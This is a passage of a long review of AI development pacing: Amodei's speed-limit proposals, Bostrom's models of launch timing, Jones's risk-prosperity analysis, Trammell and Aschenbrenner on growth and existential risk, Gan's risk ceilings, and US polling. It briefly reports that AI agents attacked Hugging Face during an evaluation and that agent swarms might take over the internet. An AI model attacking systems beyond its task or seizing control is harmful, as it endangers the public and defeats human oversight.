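They add that time brings information and also lets people write laws, develop vaccines or do safety research, which can make a harmful technology safe. If making it safe is harder at larger scales, the regulator has a second reason to go slowly, and the adaptive speed limit remains the best rule. Pacing and differential development then support each other, because slowing a technology gives its protections more time to arrive first.

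### An option to slow down

The employees of AI companies who published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026 asked for an option in much the economists' sense. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that chief executives and chief scientists were among them. They asked only for the tools to slow down, so a columnist in Deseret News (2026), who put the number of signatories at 1,376 by August, overstated their request in describing it as a slowdown until people could be sure of controlling AI. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories thought no company or country could slow AI down alone.

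Such tools would have to work at an earlier stage than existing ones, when AI systems do the research that produces the next systems. The signatories were more worried about this stage than about finished models, which American officials could already hold back. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another. The signatories wanted an international effort, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

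Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September. Earlier in the year, he had thought a substantial slowdown unworkable. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him, and he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

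He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors, so that the evaluators could check its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

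Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. The question then, he wrote, was "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason to slow down late, when researchers have something realistic to study. Bostrom has also advised pausing late.

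His answer is better on how to control AI than on what society should use it for. Researchers can test whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive. For the second question, he offers more time for public debate, which he calls "surely a good thing". It probably is, but he does not explain how a year or two of debate would lead to better decisions.

### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

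- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
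- A speed limit would prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training is substantial. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from earlier in the year, discussed blocking or deterring the *deployment* of dangerous models and warned against heavy-handed regulation. The last principle may be the hardest to apply, because someone would have to measure progress across the industry and decide how much is too much.

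For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. If a company needs 180 days to produce each new generation, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by up to half, though developers could keep working with older models in the meantime. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could make it four times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows runaway progress, which Amodei wants to prevent, much more than it slows gradual progress. Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, it doesn't change when new evidence arrives.

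On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This resembles the maturity-first view, applied one step at a time.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of its own advice. It adopted a 14-day wait, which would lengthen a 180-day cycle by at most 8 percent. It also postponed training its next model from November to January, and Amodei says this helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. That is at least a concrete answer to his question about the extra time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a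 sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race.

### Who would set the pace

Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would bind and might also benefit. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf doesn't think the industry should be left to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation, but not a version designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

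David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, but small companies cannot. A $10 million audit would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it would use up half the funds of a start-up with $20 million. Sacks adds that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

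VandeHei and Allen answer that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of most safeguards. Amodei's principles are also aimed at frontier models, which few start-ups build. The charge of regulatory capture fits some of his proposals better than others. Compulsory audits could protect large companies from small ones. But a waiting period for much stronger models would bind the leader first and give its rivals time to catch up, so a leader that cared only about its position would have little reason to want one.

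Sacks had also objected in September that companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that he is partly right. Amodei answers that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one company that refuses to take part can put the public at risk.

Lawmakers could address much of Sacks's complaint about costs by exempting models below some level of capability. They would then have to keep reconsidering that level, since a small model that anyone can download may soon do what only a frontier model can do today.

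## What delay costs and who may accept the risk

If a new AI model would lead to a cure for a disease that kills ten thousand people a day, waiting 90 days to use the model would result in 900,000 more deaths. Whether the wait is justified depends on how much danger it removes and on whose lives count.

The *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who already exist. The *impersonal view* also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on what people do now. People who hold different views can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree by millions of years about how long to wait for it. Nick Bostrom has worked out the implications of each view, in papers written 23 years apart.

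### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that delaying technological development loses potential lives, because a civilisation with very advanced technology could use the energy that stars now radiate into empty space to support people around them. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom's higher estimate also counts human minds that run on computers. A star might power 10⁴² operations a second and a brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

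Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to favor speed above all else. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can realistically delay or hasten technology by only years or decades. If the settled future would last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1 percent of it, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. Bostrom therefore estimated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

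The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that more such lives are better, and that a life counts about the same whenever someone lives it. It supports delay only if the delay makes people safer. A pause that leaves the risk unchanged is a loss on this view too, and if going slowly raises the total risk, the argument supports going faster.

The view can also require great sacrifices from people alive today. By Bostrom's exchange rate, a hundred-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Almost everyone now alive would die before the technology arrived, in return for a reduction far too small to measure.

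Bostrom noted in 2003 that the conclusion changes if only existing people count. If none of them will live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a huge disaster, but he thought it comparable to world poverty or disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, they have a strong reason to want the technology soon, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

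### An operation on everyone alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies that comparison. He likens AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Launching now raises the average person's expected remaining life, adjusted for quality, if

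risk < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The risk is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. The yearly death rate is m0 without superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch, while q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. If the death rate stays constant, remaining life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so a rate of 2.5 percent a year means 40 more years.

Bostrom estimates that people today have roughly 40 years left to live on average. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 1,400 more years of life. If life is no better than before, the highest acceptable chance of the launch killing everyone is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Even a launch with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone would give people 140 years on average, more than three times what they can expect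 now.

The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. It rises to 67 percent if those 60 years would also be twice as good.

### When to launch

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model the risk falls by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best wait in years is

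wait = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm, p is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

Suppose that p is 20 percent and that safety work steadily removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, so that the risk is 16 percent after one year and 12.8 percent after two. Then r is about 0.223, and the best wait is 3.2 years. Waiting through the first year lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, while 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit. After three years the risk is about 10 percent. Another full year would lower it by only 2 points while people kept dying at the same rate, so launching is better than waiting that long.

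If safety work removed less than about 9 percent of the risk each year, the best choice in the model would be to launch at once, even with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because the safety work is soon done. Bostrom finds long waits worthwhile mainly when the risk starts very high and falls slowly, but fast enough to make waiting useful.

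The answer also depends on how people value later years. Some care less about a year of life the further away it is, which economists call *discounting*. Life after a successful launch might also be better as well as longer. Bostrom's formulas give these results for the same example:

| Quality of life after launch | Yearly discount | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | None | 3.2 years | 10% |
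| Same as now | 3% | 3.7 years | 9% |
| Twice as good | None | 3.1 years | 10% |
| Twice as good | 3% | 1.5 years | 14% |

Discounting the future makes people more patient if the only benefit is extra centuries of life, because those centuries count for less. If life would also improve straight away, discounting makes them less patient, because they want the better life soon. Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. This lengthens the waits somewhat but doesn't change the general pattern.

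Cutting the risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth a delay of about six months on the first row's assumptions and more than ten million years on the impersonal view.

### A pause near the end

Bostrom then asks at what stage people should wait. Until someone has built a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, safety researchers can only practise on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He therefore assumes the risk falls very fast in the first weeks or months after that point, quite fast for about another year, and more slowly from then on.

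If so, a month of waiting at this stage removes more danger than a month earlier on. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach this stage quickly, sometimes by speeding development up, and then to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With regular safety tests, the best plan is for developers to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of launching on a fixed date.

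The assumed burst of progress at the end is plausible, but nobody has been able to check it. The plan also relies on the system doing no serious harm while researchers study it, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Bostrom himself warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work to less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

### Testing the model

Even on its own terms, the model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. Its death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 550,000 deaths a day in a world of eight billion, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. At the actual death rate of about 0.8 percent a year, the best wait in the undiscounted example rises from three years to about eight, and the risk at launch falls from 10 percent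 to 3 percent.

A more troubling objection comes from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic described a machine that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and would let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than 40, so the rule favours switching the machine on, which almost anyone would call monstrous.

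The critic also argued that anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is worse than the machine. Both give each person the same odds, but the machine leaves survivors who can have children and rebuild. The objection also applies at lower risks. Launching at a 10 percent risk has the same effect on average lifespan as sacrificing 800 million people to give everyone else a very long life.

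Bostrom replied that the simple rule shows only what would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what the rule leaves out. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to a lottery because a few people get everything and the rest get nothing.

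The first reply is fair to the paper, but the second conflicts with his own models, which count deaths caused by a launch the same as deaths from old age during a delay. If killing people is worse than failing to save them, deaths caused by a launch should count for more, because launching a superintelligence is something its developers do. Giving those deaths more weight would make the optimal delay longer.

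### The wish that humanity continue

Bostrom's paper shocked Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired his work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that the paper measures how long and how well existing people live but largely ignores what else they want. He, for one, cares about future generations. He suspects that if someone offered ordinary people a thousand years of life in return for even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, most would think the question mad. Overriding them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be a kind of paternalism he rejects.

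Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about ordinary people, but his main point doesn't depend on one. Many people want their grandchildren to have lives of their own, and want there to be people after them even if they have no children. A view that counts only existing people can still count these wishes, because existing people have them. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and friends, but only those already alive. He thinks this concern roughly cancels out, since the old want more time for the young and the young want help to come in time for the old.

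Even a weak wish of this kind could change the answer. In Bostrom's own version of the example, with the higher death rate, launching after 3.2 years gives people about 1,170 more years of life on average. Launching after ten years gives them about 1,080, which is 8 percent less, but cuts the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 2. Someone who would accept that loss to reduce the risk of extinction that much should prefer to wait. However, in the model about one in seven of the people now alive would die during the extra years of waiting.

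Bostrom says that his paper covers only one perspective, which he wouldn't necessarily endorse all things considered. He thinks the person-affecting view may deserve a say within a more complicated ethics, like one party in a parliament, so it is worth knowing what the view implies. His earlier papers examined the implications of the impersonal view. He adds that governments spend far more on comforts for their present citizens than on climate change or nuclear waste storage, so their behaviour is closer to the person-affecting view than to impartial concern for everyone who might ever live.

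That last claim is probably true, but caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Governments plan how to store nuclear waste for centuries, though rather badly, and they would have little reason to if they cared only about their present citizens.

Häggström thinks the disclaimers don't fully excuse Bostrom's choice to publish this analysis now and leave the impersonal one for later. He fears that policymakers will take the conclusions literally. His complaint is about how people will use the paper, and it doesn't show that studying one view at a time is a mistake. But anyone who quotes the 97 percent figure should also say what the calculation leaves out.

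### How much risk prosperity can justify

An advanced technology might make people much richer without letting them live for centuries. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examines how much risk this could justify. He first assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, or about six times as much. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption. In the model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, and then stop.

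How long society should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one in three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 percent richer and the total risk of extinction would be 4 percent.

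Jones admits that he made up the 1 percent figure. At 2 percent a year, society shouldn't use AI at all, whichever assumption about money is right.

In the more cautious case, well-being has a ceiling. If an average American's well-being today is 6, unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7. That gain could justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death. Ordinary economic growth would eventually deliver much of the gain anyway, so Jones finds that even immediate, infinite wealth justifies a one-time risk of only about 7 percent.

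Longer life has no such ceiling in his model. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise to about 30 percent. Large risks are therefore much harder to justify for a technology that mainly makes people richer, at least where they are already well off. Poor people gain more from extra income, so Jones expects them to accept more risk.

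One of Jones's results seems to contradict Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but the two papers compare different choices. When Jones gives much more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls close to zero if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90 percent if it also halves the death rate, because so many later generations would enjoy longer lives. Jones's planner must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it means losing all those longer lives. Bostrom compared having a technology sooner with having it later, so a safer start only delays the benefits. Jones notes that waiting may be best if safety research can lower the risk.

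Jones also points out that his model treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, since each person has a one in ten chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he says this could justify more caution.

### Consent to a shared risk

Häggström objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. The comparison with surgery makes this omission more obvious, because a surgeon who thinks an operation is a good bet still has to ask the patient. In this case, eight billion people would undergo the same operation at once, and they have different reasons to want it.

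Under Bostrom's formula, with the same 20 percent risk falling by a fifth each year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects to live sixty more should want to wait about five years. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would move the date forward. But no single date suits everyone, and nobody can opt out of the risk.

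People impose small risks on one another without asking, as drivers do on pedestrians. Most people accept this because they benefit from the same arrangement, the risk to each of them is tiny, and victims or their families can claim compensation. A risk of extinction is harder to defend on these grounds. Everyone might share the benefit, but the risk may be large and nobody would be left to compensate.

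Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict, since one person could then veto a cure for billions. Häggström concedes that this requirement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Majority support seems a sensible minimum, but it probably wouldn't be enough. Suppose 60 percent of the world's people voted to launch at a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. The other 3.2 billion would face that risk even though they had opposed the launch or were too young to vote. About a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen, and they have the most years to lose. People who don't exist yet can't vote either, which matters on the impersonal view. Hans Jonas would have rejected holding such a vote, because he thought nobody had the right to stake everyone's existence merely to improve life.

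Delay also affects people who haven't consented to it. A woman dying of cancer hasn't agreed to wait eight years for a safer launch. A majority vote to wait binds her as firmly as a vote to launch would bind its opponents. So requiring consent doesn't automatically favour leaving things as they are.

Two reasons still favor requiring broader agreement for a launch than for a delay. A failed launch would kill people who would otherwise have lived, whereas a delay leaves people to die of illnesses they already have or would get anyway. Most people think the first is worse, though not infinitely worse. Voters can also end a delay if they change their minds, though too late for those who have died in the meantime.

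### What the polls show

No poll has asked the whole world to accept or refuse such a gamble. American pollsters have asked simpler questions, mostly about speed. In a September 2026 survey, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked American adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slow or about right. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar support for protecting American workers. Only about half said it was extremely or very important to promote technological innovation.

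Other pollsters have found much the same. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent of American adults said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19 percent said "about the right pace", 2 percent said "too slowly" and 16 percent were not sure. In a poll from late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities in both parties thought AI was advancing too quickly (71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans), as did 59 percent of independents.

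Americans have become more concerned about AI since 2021. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks them how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. In November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, 37 percent were more concerned than excited and 18 percent were more excited than concerned. By June 2026 the figures were 52 and 9 percent. Most of the change had happened by the summer of 2023, before the more alarming events of 2026.

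These answers show that most Americans don't support the present pace of AI, but not that they oppose superintelligence. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or electricity bills. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will replace him. The questions also didn't mention a cure for ageing or give a probability of disaster, so the answers can't show whether Häggström is right about how people would answer Bostrom. And they come only from Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the people who would share the risk.

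A survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025) bears more directly on consent. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so its choice of questions calls for some caution. Few people would oppose requiring proof of safety if they heard nothing about the downsides it might have.

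In the same survey, people's top choices for who should decide how such systems develop were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies. The companies building AI, which now make most of these decisions, came fourth.

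## Whether slower development lowers the total risk

A country that halted all research would still face existing risks, such as those from its nuclear weapons. The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* therefore treats the choice between stasis and progress as a trade-off between two sets of risks. Many of the Americans who told pollsters that AI is moving too fast presumably think slower development would be safer, but Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He and Philip Trammell work out when that is true in their paper *Existential Risk and Growth*.

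### When danger depends on the level of technology

Suppose first that all the danger is state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If total risk is X, the chance of survival is e^(−X), so a total risk of 0.3 leaves a 74 percent chance.

A society might have to pass through three levels of technology before it reaches a safe one, with a risk of catastrophe of 0.1 percent a year at the first level, 0.4 percent at the second and 0.1 percent at the third. If it spends 50 years at each level, the yearly risks add up to 5 + 20 + 5 = 30 percent. If it moves twice as fast, they add up to 15 percent, and its chance of survival rises from about 74 to 86 percent. It also reaches the most dangerous level 25 years earlier. People alive at the time would see the danger rise and might well blame the speed, even though moving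 faster lowered the total risk.

If the society stops at the second level, the hazard rate stays at 0.4 percent forever, and the chance of surviving another thousand years is about 2 percent. Going backwards doesn't help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

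This argument for speed works only if technology eventually makes society safe. Otherwise, hurrying may bring catastrophe sooner. It also depends on all technologies speeding up together, so it doesn't apply to a society that makes viruses easier to engineer while vaccines improve at the old pace.

The benefit of speed is also modest by the paper's own estimates. In its main simulation, which includes a policy response to the danger, the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year and civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If the jump itself carried an extra risk of just over 1 percent, the gain would disappear.

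### When danger comes from each step

If instead all the danger is transition risk, a society becomes safer by giving up some dangerous experiments, but not by postponing them. Suppose it plans ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving all ten is about 90 percent, whether it runs them over ten years or a hundred. If it stops for good after five, its chance of survival is about 95 percent.

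Speed matters again if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly hazard as proportional to speed raised to some power. Doubling the speed halves the time the experiments take. If the power is 1, the yearly hazard also doubles, so the total hazard stays the same. If the power is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total doubles. If the power is one half, the total falls by about 29 percent.

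Real technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Let g be the speed of development, with today's speed as 1, and let S and c be the total state risk and the total transition risk at today's speed. If the yearly transition hazard grows with the square of speed, then

total risk = S/g + c × g

Going faster shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at g = √(S/c). Two societies that face the same total risk today may therefore need opposite policies:

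| Speed | Total risk if S = 16% and c = 4% | Total risk if S = 4% and c = 16% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 65% | 20% |
| Half of today's | 34% | 16% |
| Today's | 20% | 20% |
| Twice today's | 16% | 34% |
| Four times today's | 20% | 65% |

In both columns, the total grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the December 2025 version of their paper (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026) that the growth rate that minimises risk may be finite, but is above zero as long as there is any state risk. They add in their abstract that this rate "may easily be high".

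If state risk were a hundredth of transition risk, the best speed in this example would be a tenth of today's. So the result counts against stopping development permanently, but it is compatible with a drastic slowdown or a temporary pause. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year pause adds about 1 percentage point of state risk, which is worth accepting if people use the decade to reduce the risk of the next step by more than that.

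### Richer societies and safety

In the examples so far, nobody has acted to reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument is that people will do more to reduce it as they get richer. Economists have described a similar pattern for pollution, which tends to rise while a country industrialises and fall once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. They call this a *Kuznets curve*, after Simon Kuznets. Aschenbrenner proposed in a 2019 draft that existential risk follows the same curve, but warned that catastrophe might still be unavoidable if returns to research diminished rapidly.

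In the later model, society chooses what share of its potential consumption to keep, called x. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning profitable but dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, which also determines how much people could consume. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its consumption the same, and used everything else for safety, would halve its hazard rate.

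A poor society in this model gives up no consumption for safety, because people value extra consumption highly and have a less valuable future to lose. As in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, survival matters more to people as they get richer. In the simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard rate rises until about 2050 and then falls. In the long run, the share of potential consumption that people keep falls by about 1.2 percent a year, halving every 58 years. They still get richer, because technology grows faster, at 2 percent a year.

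In this model, civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before. In that case faster growth lowers the total risk, because it shortens the dangerous period and because the prospect of a better future gives people a reason to be more careful now.

With optimal policy, faster development can also lower transition risk even when rushing makes experiments disproportionately dangerous. The authors warn that their model overstates this effect because it assumes that each safety effort protects against all simultaneous experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can provide such shared protection, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

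According to a *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model wrongly made consumption the source of the danger, when the growth of technology probably drives the worst risks. In the newer model, technology can raise the hazard rate directly, which largely resolves his objection. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised the more difficult problem that fear of being conquered can drive a country to spend money on dangerous weapons however rich it is. The Cold War supports this, since the United States was among the richest countries in the world when it built up a stockpile of about 31,000 nuclear warheads in the 1960s.

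### When policymakers do not respond

The argument from wealth assumes that society will respond sensibly to danger, but a society that doubts it can manage a technology is doubting that assumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster development raises the total risk, which is the hazard rate added up over all time. The hazard rate equals the level of technology multiplied by a measure of how exposed people are to its dangers. As laws and protective tools improve, exposure falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, however fast technology advances. If technology stayed at its starting level while protection kept improving, the chance of survival would be 37 percent. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe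 is certain.

The effect of slower development on total risk depends heavily on whether protection requires time or requires technology and wealth. If legislators need twenty years to write good laws whatever the pace of research, slower development gives them time to catch up. But if the protection consists of new inventions, or if only a rich society will pay for it, slowing everything down delays the protection too.

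Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or even reverse their result. But they argue that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. Ordinary short-sightedness isn't enough, because the policymakers in their model already discount the future and may care little about humanity's long-term survival. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far less than even such policymakers should, and they call for more research on how policy goes wrong.

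The failure seems severe, judging by the available figures. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this probably greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out work on smaller disasters and the cost of regulation. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that in most scenarios it considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk alone can be justified, even for people who place no value on future generations. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year. Even if Ord's figure is a hundred times too low, the whole world spent only about $10 billion. Whether the failure will last is less clear, since governments might respond quickly after a serious accident.

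In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner listed what someone would have to believe before concluding that faster AI development lowers the total risk:

- AI will soon speed up technology across the board.
- The danger depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of development.
- Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

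Someone who rejects any of these can't rely on the paper's argument for speed. According to the slides, the argument has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI. It therefore doesn't count against Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption or differential technological development.

### A ceiling and a deadline

The effect of a delay also depends on what safety researchers achieve during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around this unknown, covering the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. Danger comes both from having a powerful AI system in the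 world and from each advance to a stronger one. What safety researchers learn reduces both kinds of danger in every later system.

A regulator in this model wants to promise two limits. The *risk ceiling* limits the hazard rate in any month. The *development deadline* limits how many months late the company may reach any level of capability, because a rival might otherwise overtake it. In the main example, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or just under 5 percent, for three companies together. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more.

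Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month from use alone, or a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety researchers would have to halve the rate nearly six times. If they had all the company's computing power and were as productive as Gan's main example assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months. The total would be about 17 months, within the 30 the company has. If research were only half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the company would have to break one of the promises.

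The regulator therefore can't guarantee both promises unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the example assumes. Changing the timetable can't lower this threshold, because the calculation already assumes that the company uses all its computing power for safety for the whole 30 months, when in practice it also has to develop the model.

Gan's plan for doing both starts with a year in which the company works only on safety. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

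At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main example. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. That loss seems small because the later services are so valuable, but customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years. A company would probably not agree to that unless a government forced it to.

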